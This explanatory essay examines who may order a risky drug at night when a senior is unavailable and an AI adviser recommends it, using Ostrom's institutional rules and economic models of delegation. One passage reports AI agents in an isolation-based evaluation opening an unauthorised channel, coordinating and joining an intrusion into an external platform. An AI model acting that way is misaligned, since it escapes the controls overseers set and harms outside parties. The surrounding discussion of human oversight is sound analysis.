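# Who may take high-risk decisions when an AI advises: the roles of trust and senior availability

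## The question and the terms it needs

Teams that face dangerous decisions usually settle in advance who may take them. A hospital lets a newly qualified doctor prescribe paracetamol but reserves certain drugs and procedures for senior doctors. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) observe in *'Team-in-the-loop'* that what a doctor may do can depend on whether a senior is available to oversee the decision and on how much the senior trusts the junior. They apply a scheme by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, in which a "choice rule" specifies what the holder of a position must, may or may not do at a given point.

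An AI adviser is any system that recommends an option to the people deciding. It bears on both conditions because it can supply an answer when the senior does not, and somebody has to decide how far to trust it. Some junior doctors already use AI this way. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, 15 of whom used AI daily or several times a week. Nine described using it to check a view they had already formed, taking reassurance from the AI instead of from their trainer. One explained that in a hospital you simply call the senior physician, but in a practice you are on your own.

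### A night on the ward

In an invented case, a junior doctor is looking after a woman at three in the morning, ten days after her abdominal surgery. She has become breathless and her blood pressure is falling, so the junior suspects a large clot in her lungs. A clot-dissolving drug could save her, but it could also cause a fatal bleed, which the recent operation makes more likely. She is too unstable to go for the scan that would settle the diagnosis. The hospital's AI adviser, which has her notes and test results, recommends the drug. The hospital reserves this decision for the consultant, the senior doctor in charge of her care, who is at home and may not answer the phone.

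The hospital could allocate the decision in four ways. It could make the junior wait for the consultant, let the junior decide alone, let the junior decide with the AI's advice, or let the AI decide.

Waiting for a senior doctor leaves the decision with the person who knows most about such cases, but the patient may not have time to wait. *Perceptions of UK medical graduates' preparedness for practice* reports that new doctors knew they should call for help, and also that they would sometimes have to act before it came. A consultant may also give worse advice at three in the morning than at noon. Of the 1,085 anaesthesiologists surveyed in *Nighttime working as perceived by Italian anesthesiologists* (Galvano, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023), 67% believed that lost sleep affected their performance significantly or extremely.

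If the junior decides alone, the team saves time but risks a decision beyond the junior's competence. The hospital ethnography *Deus Ex Machina* describes a real case similar to the invented one, but without an AI adviser. A consultant had firmly ruled out a form of breathing support through a mask for a woman with severe respiratory failure. Overnight, a registrar (a doctor still training as a specialist), alone and under pressure from the family, started it anyway. At the morning meeting, the consultant criticised the decision in the registrar's absence and offered no alternative for the nights. The next night the registrar increased the pressures, and the woman died in the morning with the mask on. The account doesn't establish whether the treatment harmed her, but it shows that a consultant's prohibition may have little effect once the consultant has gone home.

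AI advice helps when it is right, but when it is wrong, the junior can do worse than with no advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time unaided and 50% of the time when shown inaccurate AI predictions. Inexperience seems to make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. One of Dreher's trainees remarked that it takes a certain amount of knowledge to notice that the AI is wrong. Time pressure may also make things worse. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people under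 time pressure did not adopt the AI's errors more often, though this happened so rarely that the experiment could easily have missed a change. Their performance still fell further than the shortage of time alone would explain.

Letting the AI decide avoids both the wait for a senior and the junior's inexperience. It also removes the person who might notice something not yet in the notes, such as fresh blood on the wound dressing, and leaves unclear who will answer to the family. Existing practice offers only distant parallels. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), an AI collected clinic patients' histories before their appointments, a much less dangerous task than ordering a drug that may kill the patient. Human safety supervisors watched, but reported that the conversations largely ran without their help and that they mostly observed.

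### Authority on paper and in practice

Decision authority is the right to make a choice that others in the team must act on. The consultant has it over the clot-dissolving drug, because a nurse who receives the order must prepare the infusion. The junior has it over oxygen and fluids. Nobody has to act on the AI's recommendation, however good it is, so the AI has no decision authority unless the hospital lets it decide.

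*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) separates a first-order decision, such as whether to give the drug, from a second-order decision about how to make that choice, including who should decide and on whose advice. The paper treats acting on an AI's recommendation as one form of delegating. On the ward, much of the second-order decision falls to the least senior doctor involved, who chooses whether to phone a senior, how long to let the phone ring, and whether to consult the AI before or after the call.

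In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. The consultant who ruled out the breathing support had formal authority over its use, but the registrar had real authority during the night.

### Trust and reliance

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, reproduced on UC San Diego's *Trust* page, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In this sense, trusting an adviser means being willing to depend on its judgement when an error would cause serious harm. On the ward, the consultant may trust the junior, the junior may trust the AI, and the consultant may trust the junior's manual skill but not their use of the AI.

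An adviser's trustworthiness is how reliable it actually is on the decision at hand. An AI might be right about most clots but unreliable for patients who have just had surgery, if its training data contained few of them. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness in each case. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) follow earlier work by Muir in describing calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and actual performance. If the AI is unreliable for post-operative patients, the junior should trust it less after learning that the patient has had surgery.

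Opinion surveys cannot establish whether trust is calibrated, because respondents' answers do not measure how well the AI systems perform. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), for example, 47% of acute-care respondents agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights, but their answers cannot show whether they or the colleagues who doubted this were right.

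Reliance is whether people follow, adjust or ignore advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides reliance particularly when complexity and unexpected situations make it impractical to understand the automation completely. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that reliance can still differ from trust. For example, a junior who has little trust in the AI may follow its advice anyway because there is no one else to ask.

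Raees and Papangelis use the term "appropriate reliance" only for telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. If the AI is right on 90 nights in 100, a junior who always obeys it is also right on 90 nights but catches none of the ten errors. A hospital that cared only about results might still prefer that junior to one who is right on 70 nights unaided, but it could not justify calling the junior a check on the AI.

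Deference is giving up a judgement one has already formed for another's because of their rank, expertise or reputation. Say the junior has examined the woman and concluded that the drug is too dangerous. If the consultant orders it by phone and the junior complies without mentioning the bleeding, the junior has deferred to rank. The junior might also drop the objection because the AI has a good reputation in the hospital. Deference to a machine overlaps with automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

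### Absent, costly to disturb, or overloaded

Availability means that the team can reach an authorised senior, and that the senior can attend to the case, before the decision has to be made. The senior need not be in the building. *Learning Out of Hours* (Thomas, 2026), a review of junior doctors' night and weekend work, likewise defines supervision by seniors' availability and involvement, without requiring their continuous presence. Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority. A fallback rule specifies who may act when nobody can reach the authorised person.

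"The consultant wasn't available" can describe three different situations. In one, the consultant is absent, with the phone off or out of signal. In Galvano's survey, 17% of respondents usually had no colleague to discuss a difficult decision with at night. Fallback rules exist for this situation, but a written rule may not be enough. The hospital in *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System* required a registrar or someone more senior to lead the response to certain calls about deteriorating patients. Junior doctors reported that they often arrived first and were occasionally the only ones to arrive. Under the protocol, they were then supposed to call the medical emergency team, but they were often unsure of their options.

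Even when a consultant is available, a junior may not want to call. In a survey of Italian anaesthesiologists, 34% said they did not feel comfortable calling the on-call colleague in to the hospital at night, and 31% said they only sometimes did. Of the 706 who gave a main reason, 52% did not want to cost a colleague sleep before a working day, 21% expected an argument about whether the case justified coming in, and 9% cited the colleague's seniority. Half of all respondents were senior consultants, so juniors' timidity cannot explain the whole result. The respondents chose to take part and the response rate is unknown, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

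Junior doctors can worry about asking seniors for help. In *Factors influencing escalation of care by junior medical officers* (2014), Rotella, Yu and colleagues questioned 50 junior doctors at one hospital. Concern about waking seniors affected 36% of them, while only 12% admitted to limiting escalation for fear of criticism or conflict. In *Preserving professional credibility* (2009), Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues found that trainees consider their own standing as well as the patient's needs before asking for support.

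An AI adviser may change behaviour most on a night like this. It answers the junior without waking anybody, so it could reduce calls to consultants who would have picked up. Dreher's interviews make that plausible, though they covered only a small group of trainees in outpatient practices, and the interviewers did not count calls.

There are also nights when the consultant is nearby but busy with four other patients. In *Supervision and feedback for junior medical staff in Australian emergency departments*, one director described a rule that junior staff must discuss cases with a senior within 30 minutes, and conceded that overcrowding sometimes prevented this. A junior can usually find an overloaded consultant and may get an answer, but the consultant will have heard only a ten-second summary of the case.

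These differences matter when a hospital writes its fallback rule. The rule "If the consultant is unavailable, the junior may act on the AI's advice" does not specify whether a consultant whom nobody has called counts as unavailable. If so, a junior who is reluctant to wake the consultant gains the authority to decide by not calling. Requiring two calls and a ten-minute wait would prevent this, but the wait would be too long for a patient who needs a decision within five minutes. The requirement also would not help when the consultant answers the phone but is overloaded.

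### When the named decision-maker controls little

Suppose the consultant does answer. The authorised person will decide, as the hospital's rule requires, but the consultant has not seen the woman tonight. The junior reads out her blood pressure, her oxygen level and the AI's recommendation, and the consultant agrees.

Aghion and Tirole explained this kind of agreement by the difference in what superiors and subordinates know. A superior with the power to overrule will hold back when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing, because a poorly informed superior who intervenes may choose something worse. They listed overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority. On the ward, control may pass beyond the junior to the AI when the junior also accepts its advice on trust.

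Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet to be effective:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise the risk and an action that would reduce it
- self-control, the ability to choose a course and carry it through
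- fitting intentions, which include wanting to reduce the risk

The consultant on the phone can refuse the drug and presumably wants the patient to live, but is limited mainly by knowledge. The junior knows more about the patient, though perhaps less about the drug. A consultant who has just been woken may also struggle to stay attentive, which Sterz and colleagues treat as part of self-control. Sterz and colleagues also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Another example would be an override button that files a comment but does not stop the infusion from starting.

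A doctor's signature on the order is therefore weak evidence of who controlled the decision. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) argues that in clinical AI generally, a nominal human checkpoint may satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged. It calls on institutions to specify who reviews a recommendation, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) adds that the clinician needs enough time to reject the output and a safe way to proceed when the system is unavailable. A hospital whose only fallback is the AI has no plan for when the AI also fails to answer.

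A person can remain responsible for an outcome they no longer control. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. A hospital or a court might still hold someone in that position to account. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, warns that junior doctors could become passive supervisors of an AI while remaining liable.

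### What different kinds of evidence can show

Institutional analysis can map who may act under existing rules and where an AI would disturb those rules. Morgan and colleagues did this for hospitals in England and Wales, mostly from published literature, and present the result as an illustration that needs empirical work. Formal models from economics and decision theory can show what follows if, for example, the consultant knows more but answers late. The modeller has to find out from other sources how often consultants answer late.

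In experiments on advice, the researcher knows when the advice is wrong, but the participants seldom resemble doctors on a ward. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Research on rank in working teams comes closer to studying people who have something to lose by speaking up. Hospital studies can compare errors and deaths when a senior is on site with those when a senior is on call, but nights also differ from days in ways other than senior presence.

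Laws and professional codes establish formal authority and liability, but they do not determine who has real authority. That has to be studied in practice, including through records of deployed systems. These records can show what organisations have actually let an AI do and, where someone documented it, what went wrong.

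## Institutional analysis of who may act

A hospital that wants to change who may order the clot-dissolving drug at night must first work out which of its rules determine who may order it now. Elinor Ostrom, known for her studies of how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation, helped to develop the Institutional Analysis and Development framework for questions like this. *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (Ostrom, 2005) explains the framework in detail.

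The basic unit of the framework is the "action situation", a setting in which people in particular positions choose among actions, with some information, some control over the outcome and something to gain or lose. The 3 a.m. decision about the drug is one action situation, and the senior doctors' review meeting the next day is another. Rules, physical facts and the character of the community all shape these situations. A clot can kill within minutes whatever the hospital's policy, and doctors who have worked together for years may need fewer formal checks than strangers. Ostrom concentrated on rules partly because they may be easier to change than the other two.

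The Institutional Analysis and Development framework gives researchers a common way to describe a situation, but they need a separate theory to predict what people will do in it. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, points out that Ostrom regarded the framework as neither a theory nor a model.

### Seven kinds of rule

Ostrom and Sue Crawford sorted rules by the part of the action situation each one affects most directly. The ward examples here are invented.

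| Kind of rule | What it settles | Example on the ward at night |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | The night team has a consultant on call, a junior on duty and an AI adviser |
| Boundary | Who may take up or leave a role | Only a doctor who has finished the hospital's induction may be the night junior |
| Choice | What the holder of a role must, must not or may do at a given point | The junior may give oxygen but must not order the clot-dissolving drug |
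| Aggregation | How a decision comes about when several people have a say | If the consultant and the junior disagree, the consultant's view prevails |
| Information | Who must, may or must not tell whom what | The junior must mention the recent operation when phoning the consultant |
| Payoff | What people gain or lose by their actions | A consultant who takes a call at night may start late the next day |
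| Scope | Which outcomes must, must not or may result | A patient in this state must have a treatment decision within 15 minutes, however the team reaches it |

Creating a position for the AI does not settle what it may do. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes how, in systems where several AI agents do research together, an agent with the role of "critic" may identify a problem without having the authority to stop the work. An AI safety checker on the ward could likewise flag the recent operation, and the infusion could still go ahead.

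### Choice rules

Choice rules, also known as authority rules, often make an action depend on circumstances or on what has happened so far. In one of Ostrom's examples, a power-plant employee may open a turbine only when the water is above a minimum level. For the junior, the equivalent condition might be that a call has gone unanswered or that the consultant has already consented.

These rules affect how much power a team has as well as who holds it. If the hospital lets the junior order the drug when the consultant can't be reached, the consultant loses no power, and the team can give it at times when nobody could authorise it before.

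Escalation usually needs more than one kind of rule. "The junior must phone the consultant" is an information rule because it requires one person to tell another something. It doesn't settle who may act if the call fails or help doesn't come, so a hospital with pages of instructions about calling for help may still have no rule for those cases.

A rule that permits an action may also need a second rule to support it. Following the economist John Commons, Crawford and Ostrom distinguish permission to do something from a right to do it, which exists only if someone else has a duty to respect it. If the hospital lets the junior order the drug in an emergency but gives the nurse no duty to prepare it, the nurse can insist on waiting for the consultant. The junior then has permission to order the drug but lacks decision authority.

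*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a radiology example that combines compulsory and optional actions. Predefined escalation rules apply to critical findings, while radiologists may accept, reject or ignore the AI's output. The AI has no decision authority, although it could gain real authority if busy radiologists accepted nearly all its output.

### Writing a rule out in full

Crawford and Ostrom's "grammar of institutions" divides a rule into five parts: who it applies to; whether they may, must or must not do something; the action or outcome; the conditions; and an "or else" that sets the penalty. A statement without the "or else" is a norm, such as a notice telling office workers to clean the microwave after using it. A statement that also lacks the "may", "must" or "must not" is a shared strategy, such as the original caller ringing back if the phone line drops.

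Each row below is an invented rule for the ward and reads across as a sentence.

| Name | Who | May, must or must not | Action | Conditions | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered call | The junior on duty | may | order the clot-dissolving drug | if the consultant has not answered two calls five minutes apart | or else anyone who blocks the order faces a disciplinary review |
| Trusted junior | The junior on duty | must not | order the drug | while the consultant is out of reach, unless the consultant has signed a statement trusting this junior with such cases | or else the hospital bars the junior from night duty |
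| Trusted AI | The junior on duty | must | carry out the AI's recommendation about the drug | if no senior has answered within ten minutes and the latest audit found the AI reliable for patients soon after surgery | or else the junior faces a disciplinary review |

The unanswered-call and trusted-junior rules conflict when a junior has no signed statement, because one allows the junior to act and the other forbids it. The hospital would have to choose between the two rules or rewrite them.

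These rules use a signature and an audit to represent trust because a nurse at three in the morning cannot check whom or what a consultant trusts. The signature records that the consultant is willing to depend on the junior. The audit measures how trustworthy the AI is, so the audit condition could be met even if every consultant in the hospital distrusted the AI.

The trusted-AI rule gives the AI decision authority because the junior must act on its choice. Changing "must" to "may" would return the decision to the junior and make the AI an adviser again.

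Crawford and Ostrom count a penalty as an "or else" only if it results from a collective decision, another rule or norm allows or requires somebody to impose it, and somebody has the job of watching for breaches. A phone log could show whether the junior made two calls. If nobody checks the log, the hospital has at most a norm about calling, even if its policy document threatens discipline.

It is hard to see what would count as a penalty for the AI itself. Crawford and Ostrom expect guilt and pride to help make people follow norms and rules. *Institutional AI* (2026), which draws on their grammar to govern AI agents, acknowledges that AI systems might lack reliable counterparts to people's internal motivations. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that accountability must therefore rest with identifiable human or organisational operators, supported by records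 of what the AI did. The trusted-AI rule fails that standard because it penalises the junior for disobeying the AI but sets no consequence for the hospital or the supplier if the AI is wrong.

### What a missing fallback rule leaves open

Suppose the hospital's only rule about the drug is that the consultant decides. Ostrom and Crawford propose default conditions for when a rule is missing. In a legal system that presumes freedom, people may by default take any physically possible action, while in one that presumes prohibition, they may do only what a rule permits. The hospital has no rule for unanswered calls, so the junior could presume either, and whether the woman is treated or left to wait might depend on which presumption the junior happens to hold.

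The silence leaves open whether the decision passes to another senior doctor and whether the nurse must prepare the drug on the junior's order. The junior also cannot tell whether having the AI's recommendation changes what they may do.

A fallback rule needs a definition of "unavailable", which is a different kind of statement. *IG Parser* (2025), which presents software for encoding rules, describes Frantz and Siddiki's later version of the grammar, which includes "constitutive" statements. These define the actors, actions or statuses that other rules refer to. An example would be "A consultant counts as unavailable after two unanswered calls."

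A similar gap arises when several people must agree but don't. Ostrom and Crawford recount laboratory experiments in which Grether, Isaac and Plott simulated the allocation of airport landing slots. The committees needed unanimous agreement, and the experimenters varied what would happen without it. Either everyone kept their existing slots, or the slots were allocated at random, or those with the most slots lost some to those with few or none. The results depended strongly on which default applied. If a hospital requires the consultant and the AI to agree before anyone gives the drug, and the default is to withhold it, the AI can veto the consultant's decision to give it.

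### Clinical oversight in England and Wales

Morgan and colleagues applied all seven kinds of rule to how clinicians in England and Wales oversee decisions. They drew on official reports and guidance as well as academic papers, and made some use of the limited empirical evidence on how people use AI.

Their main conclusion is that a team usually does the overseeing, so "team in the loop" is a better description than "human in the loop". Each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, but juniors, other specialists and the patient all contribute to the decision. Much of the checking happens in conversation, when a senior questions a junior about a recommendation and learns from the answers how well the junior understands the case. Juniors may hold back opinions and even relevant facts because of the difference in rank.

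Morgan and colleagues link choice rules to a senior's availability and trust, but only briefly and cautiously. They cite Kennedy and colleagues' earlier work on supervision for the point about trust. They do not specify whether a junior gains authority or has to wait when the senior is away, and their wording fits either reading.

Morgan and colleagues' remark about trust concerns a junior doctor, and other parts of their analysis give reasons to be careful about extending it to an AI adviser. A consultant can come to trust a junior by questioning them over many months. The junior also has a licence to protect and depends on seniors' assessments for promotion, which gives the consultant some assurance that the junior will take care. The AI is under no comparable pressure. Morgan and colleagues add that clinicians may have less incentive to "train" and oversee an AI than to teach a junior,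 and that errors in its output may be harder to identify and understand on the spot. A hospital could reasonably trust an AI because of its test results, but this would be a different basis for trust from the one the paper describes.

The paper is an illustration and does not measure outcomes. It does not count unanswered calls, delayed treatments or decisions that juniors took alone, so it cannot show how often authority shifts in practice or whether patients benefit when it does. Morgan and colleagues think the AI's effect on clinicians' choices may be hard to measure one person at a time, and suggest assessing whole teams instead.

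### Written rules and rules in use

Ostrom was interested mainly in "rules in use", the rules people would cite if colleagues asked them to justify their actions. A written rule that nobody knows about and that affects nobody's behaviour is not a rule in use. To find a ward's rules in use, a researcher might ask a junior how they would explain to a colleague why they had not phoned the consultant. Answers such as "I could handle it" or "You don't ring her for that" would reveal more about these rules than the written policy. This method has limits, because people follow some rules so habitually that they struggle to put them into words.

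Cole criticises Ostrom for leaving the relation between formal law and rules in use largely unexplained, and proposes three possibilities. The written rule may match what people do, as it would if no junior ordered the drug without the consultant. Social norms may modify it, so that "Call the consultant about any deterioration" becomes "Call once you have tried everything yourself". Or the written rule may have no evident relation to practice. Cole adds that a rule with very weak enforcement eventually no longer counts as a rule, though there is no objective point at which this happens.

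AI use can spread before there are clear rules for it. In a 2024 survey by Bright and colleagues, which Morgan and colleagues cite, 45% of UK public-sector professionals knew of generative AI use in their area of work and 22% used it themselves, but only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance. Without guidance, staff may decide among themselves when it is acceptable to act on an AI's answer, and the hospital may not find out until something goes wrong.

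AI agents can also depart from the arrangements their designers intended. Törnberg cites an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed their own conventions and division of labour. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A single adviser on a ward is a very different case, but the incident is a reason to check what an AI system does as well as what its instructions permit.

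### How one rule changes the effect of another

Ostrom and Crawford warn against studying rules one at a time. In one of their examples, a judge must return stolen goods and punish the thief, so a thief gains nothing by stealing. If the judge is only permitted to do so, the judge's brother has a reason to risk stealing.

Payoff rules can have a similar effect on the ward. Crawford and Ostrom represent a norm by adjusting a person's payoffs for obeying or breaking it, and they separate internal penalties such as guilt from external ones such as other people's disapproval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the junior gains 5 from the consultant's opinion but loses 2 through guilt and 4 through the consultant's irritation for breaking the ward's norm against waking people. The total loss of 6 exceeds the gain, so the junior doesn't call. The hospital then lets consultants start late after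 a night call, which reduces the loss from their irritation to 2. The total loss is now 4, so the junior calls.

Next, the hospital introduces the AI adviser. If its opinion is worth 3 to the junior and contains nothing beyond what the consultant would have mentioned, a call adds only 2. A call must add at least 4 to be worthwhile, so the junior once again stops calling. The choice rule that reserves the drug for the consultant has not changed, but the consultant has lost the chance to apply it.

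The hospital might counteract this with a new information rule requiring the AI to send every high-risk recommendation to the consultant's phone. The consultant could then ring the ward without the junior having to decide whether to wake anybody. But too many alerts might lead the consultant to silence the phone.

Some experimental evidence supports the general point that rules change what the same participants do. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), AI agents traded in simulated markets under different rules while supply and demand stayed fixed. Changing only the rules altered prices, the quantity traded, efficiency and the division of the gains. The experiment was small, with five trading periods and four families of AI model, and it included no human decision-makers, so it provides no estimate of how much a new rule would change doctors' behaviour.

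### Studies that go beyond a single mapping

*From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) used Ostrom's seven kinds of rule to classify 109 documents from PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three open-source toolkits for building AI systems. It then traced the documents' history through more than 1,700 recorded changes. Rules about everyday work, such as how to submit code, generally appeared early and changed often. Many rules about roles and hierarchy appeared later, changed less and varied more between projects.

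If hospitals follow the same pattern, they may write detailed instructions for using an AI adviser before they settle who may act on its advice. This is conjecture, because software volunteers and night-shift doctors work under very different pressures. Qiu and colleagues also examined only written rules, so their method would miss a ward's unwritten norm against waking the consultant.

Other researchers have used the framework to study who may make the rules. Ostrom distinguishes three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily decisions, collective-choice rules govern how people make operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may take part in that process. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025) compares AI governance in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates at these levels. In the Emirates, for example, a constitutional rule gives the Minister of State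 for AI authority to issue binding directives. The distinction also applies in a hospital, where a consultant who tells the junior "Just do what the AI recommends and don't ring me" is making a new operational rule, perhaps without the authority to do so.

Törnberg proposes to test different rules by placing matched groups of AI agents under them, then comparing what the groups produce and whether they keep to human purposes. One proposed principle is that authority should follow explicit rules and remain open to challenge, with a record of each decision and an independent route of appeal. An appeal could help a hospital correct its rules afterwards, but it would come too late for a patient who needed a drug within minutes. The experiments would also leave out the consultant who does not answer and the junior who is reluctant to call, because all the participants are AI agents.

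## Economic models of authority and effort

A rule about who may order the clot-dissolving drug can also change how hard people work before anyone orders it. A junior who expects the consultant to overrule them has less reason to spend ten minutes searching the notes for signs of bleeding. Economists have studied this effect with models in which people pursue their own interests and gathering information takes effort.

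### Control and initiative

Aghion and Tirole modelled a principal, who starts with the right to decide, and an agent, who works for the principal. On a ward, the principal could be the consultant and the agent the junior, choosing between treatments. At first neither knows what any treatment would achieve. Each can investigate, and more effort makes them more likely to learn what all the treatments are worth. Some treatments are so harmful that a person who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than guess.

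A consultant who has learned the answer picks the treatment they prefer, but one who has learned nothing approves an informed junior's proposal. In that case the junior has real authority.

The more the consultant investigates, the less the junior's own investigation matters, so the junior does less of it. An overloaded consultant with twenty sick patients learns less about each and approves some treatments they would otherwise have rejected, but the juniors investigate harder because their proposals usually go through. The consultant may gain or lose overall. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm should hire past the point where another subordinate is worth the extra supervision, because an overloaded manager has to leave subordinates alone. That reasoning suits decisions where the worst likely result is a mediocre choice. Aghion and Tirole assumed that the subordinate's favourite project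 always benefits the manager at least a little, whereas a junior's favourite treatment could kill the patient.

The consultant can go further and hand over formal authority. The junior then investigates harder still, since nobody can overrule them, and the consultant has less to supervise. Delegation is more likely to benefit the principal when the decision matters little to them, when they can trust the agent, and when they have little experience of the matter. Trust here means only that what the agent wants is also good for the principal, not that the agent is competent. The decision to give the clot-dissolving drug matters a great deal and consultants know it well, so the model favours reserving it for them, as long as they can be reached by phone.

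Aghion and Tirole also considered "contingent delegation", in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later at a cost. A hospital could use this for a course of antibiotics, which the consultant can change in the morning. Contingent delegation would work badly for a drug that may cause a fatal bleed within the hour.

### Taking advice or handing over the decision

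Sometimes the junior knows the answer and the consultant has to rely on what the junior reports. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking a better-informed agent for advice with letting the agent decide. The principal does better by delegating as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

An invented example shows why. The ideal dose of a drug, by the consultant's standards, is between 0 and 1. The junior has examined the patient and knows the ideal dose, while the consultant considers every dose in that range equally likely. The junior always prefers a dose 0.1 higher than the ideal. The consultant's loss is the square of the difference between the ideal dose and the dose given.

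If the junior decides, the gap is 0.1 and the loss is 0.01. If the consultant decides, the consultant can't rely on exact figures from the junior, because the consultant would subtract 0.1 from them and the junior, expecting this, would add more. The junior can credibly say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. The consultant then gives 0.15 or 0.65, and the average loss is about 0.031. Having the consultant decide, to guard against the junior's small bias, therefore roughly triples the loss.

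With a bias of 0.3, the result reverses. The consultant would lose 0.09 by letting the junior choose, and slightly less, 0.083, by ignoring the junior and always giving 0.5.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, note that Dessein's result that delegation is better when the bias is small can fail if the size of the conflict depends on something only the agent knows. For example, a junior might share the consultant's aims on most nights but badly want to avoid one procedure they have never performed alone. The hospital may not know how far an AI adviser's recommendations depart from the hospital's aims.

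Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this. In its model, a veto is better for any feasible degree of conflict if it stops the agent from making poor proposals and such proposals would otherwise be common enough. A consultant's veto might therefore be useful mainly because it stops juniors from proposing poor orders, in which case a count of refusals would understate its value.

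### Giving authority to a junior or an AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model by letting an AI do the principal's investigating. On the ward, the principal is now the hospital, which writes the rule in advance. The options have these payoffs:

| Option | Payoff to the hospital | Payoff to the junior |
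|---|---|---|
| The hospital's favourite treatment | B | βb |
| The junior's favourite treatment | αB | b |
| A harmful treatment | a large loss | a large loss |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |

Both α and β are above 0 and at most 1. If α is 0.8, the hospital gets 80% of its best payoff when the junior gets their way. If β is 0.5, the junior gets half of their best payoff when the hospital gets its way. Their preferences might differ because the junior prefers a treatment that needs less monitoring overnight.

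The AI identifies the payoffs with probability E, its capability, and the junior does so with probability e, which is also the junior's level of effort. Effort costs the junior g(e), and each extra bit costs more than the last. Events then follow in order:

1. The hospital gives final authority to the junior or to the AI.
2. The junior chooses how much effort to make.
3. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports the payoffs of any options it chooses, and the other can verify the report.
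4. Whoever has authority selects a treatment.

When the junior has authority, they choose their own preferred option if they have identified the payoffs, and otherwise accept the AI's recommendation, if it has one. The hospital's expected payoff is then eαB + (1 − e)EB. When the AI has authority, it chooses the hospital's preferred option if it has identified the payoffs, and otherwise accepts the junior's proposal. The hospital's expected payoff is then EB + (1 − E)eαB.

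The junior increases effort until the extra cost equals the extra benefit. Under AI authority, the junior's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, so the extra benefit is (1 − E)b. A junior with authority can also use those findings when the AI does have an answer, by replacing the hospital's preferred option with their own. That adds E(b − βb), for a total of (1 − βE)b. This exceeds (1 − E)b whenever β is below 1, so giving authority to the AI lowers the junior's effort. A more capable AI also lowers effort, whoever has authority.

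If β is 1, the junior is as happy with the hospital's choice as with their own and works just as hard without authority, so the hospital has no reason to prefer human authority. In this model, the case for letting people decide rests on their wish to get their own way, which is an odd reason to trust a doctor with a dangerous drug. The model leaves out the possibility that a conscientious junior might work harder because the patient's life depends on them.

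### A worked example

Let α = 0.8, β = 0.5, and b = B = 1. If effort e costs e²/2, its marginal cost is e, so the junior's effort equals its marginal benefit.

| AI capability (E) | Who has authority | Junior's effort | Hospital's payoff | Chance that neither finds an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Junior | 0.8 | 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72 | 12% |
| 0.4 | AI | 0.6 | 0.40 + 0.288 = 0.688 | 24% |
| 0.8 | Junior | 0.6 | 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80 | 8% |
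| 0.8 | AI | 0.2 | 0.80 + 0.032 = 0.832 | 16% |

The hospital should let the junior decide when the AI's capability is 0.4 and let the AI decide when it is 0.8. In general, the hospital's payoff is 0.8 − 0.4E + 0.5E² under the junior's authority and 0.8 − 0.6E + 0.8E² under the AI's. The two are equal at a capability of two thirds. (A simplified condition in the working paper would favour the AI at every capability here, but it doesn't follow from the paper's own equations for effort.)

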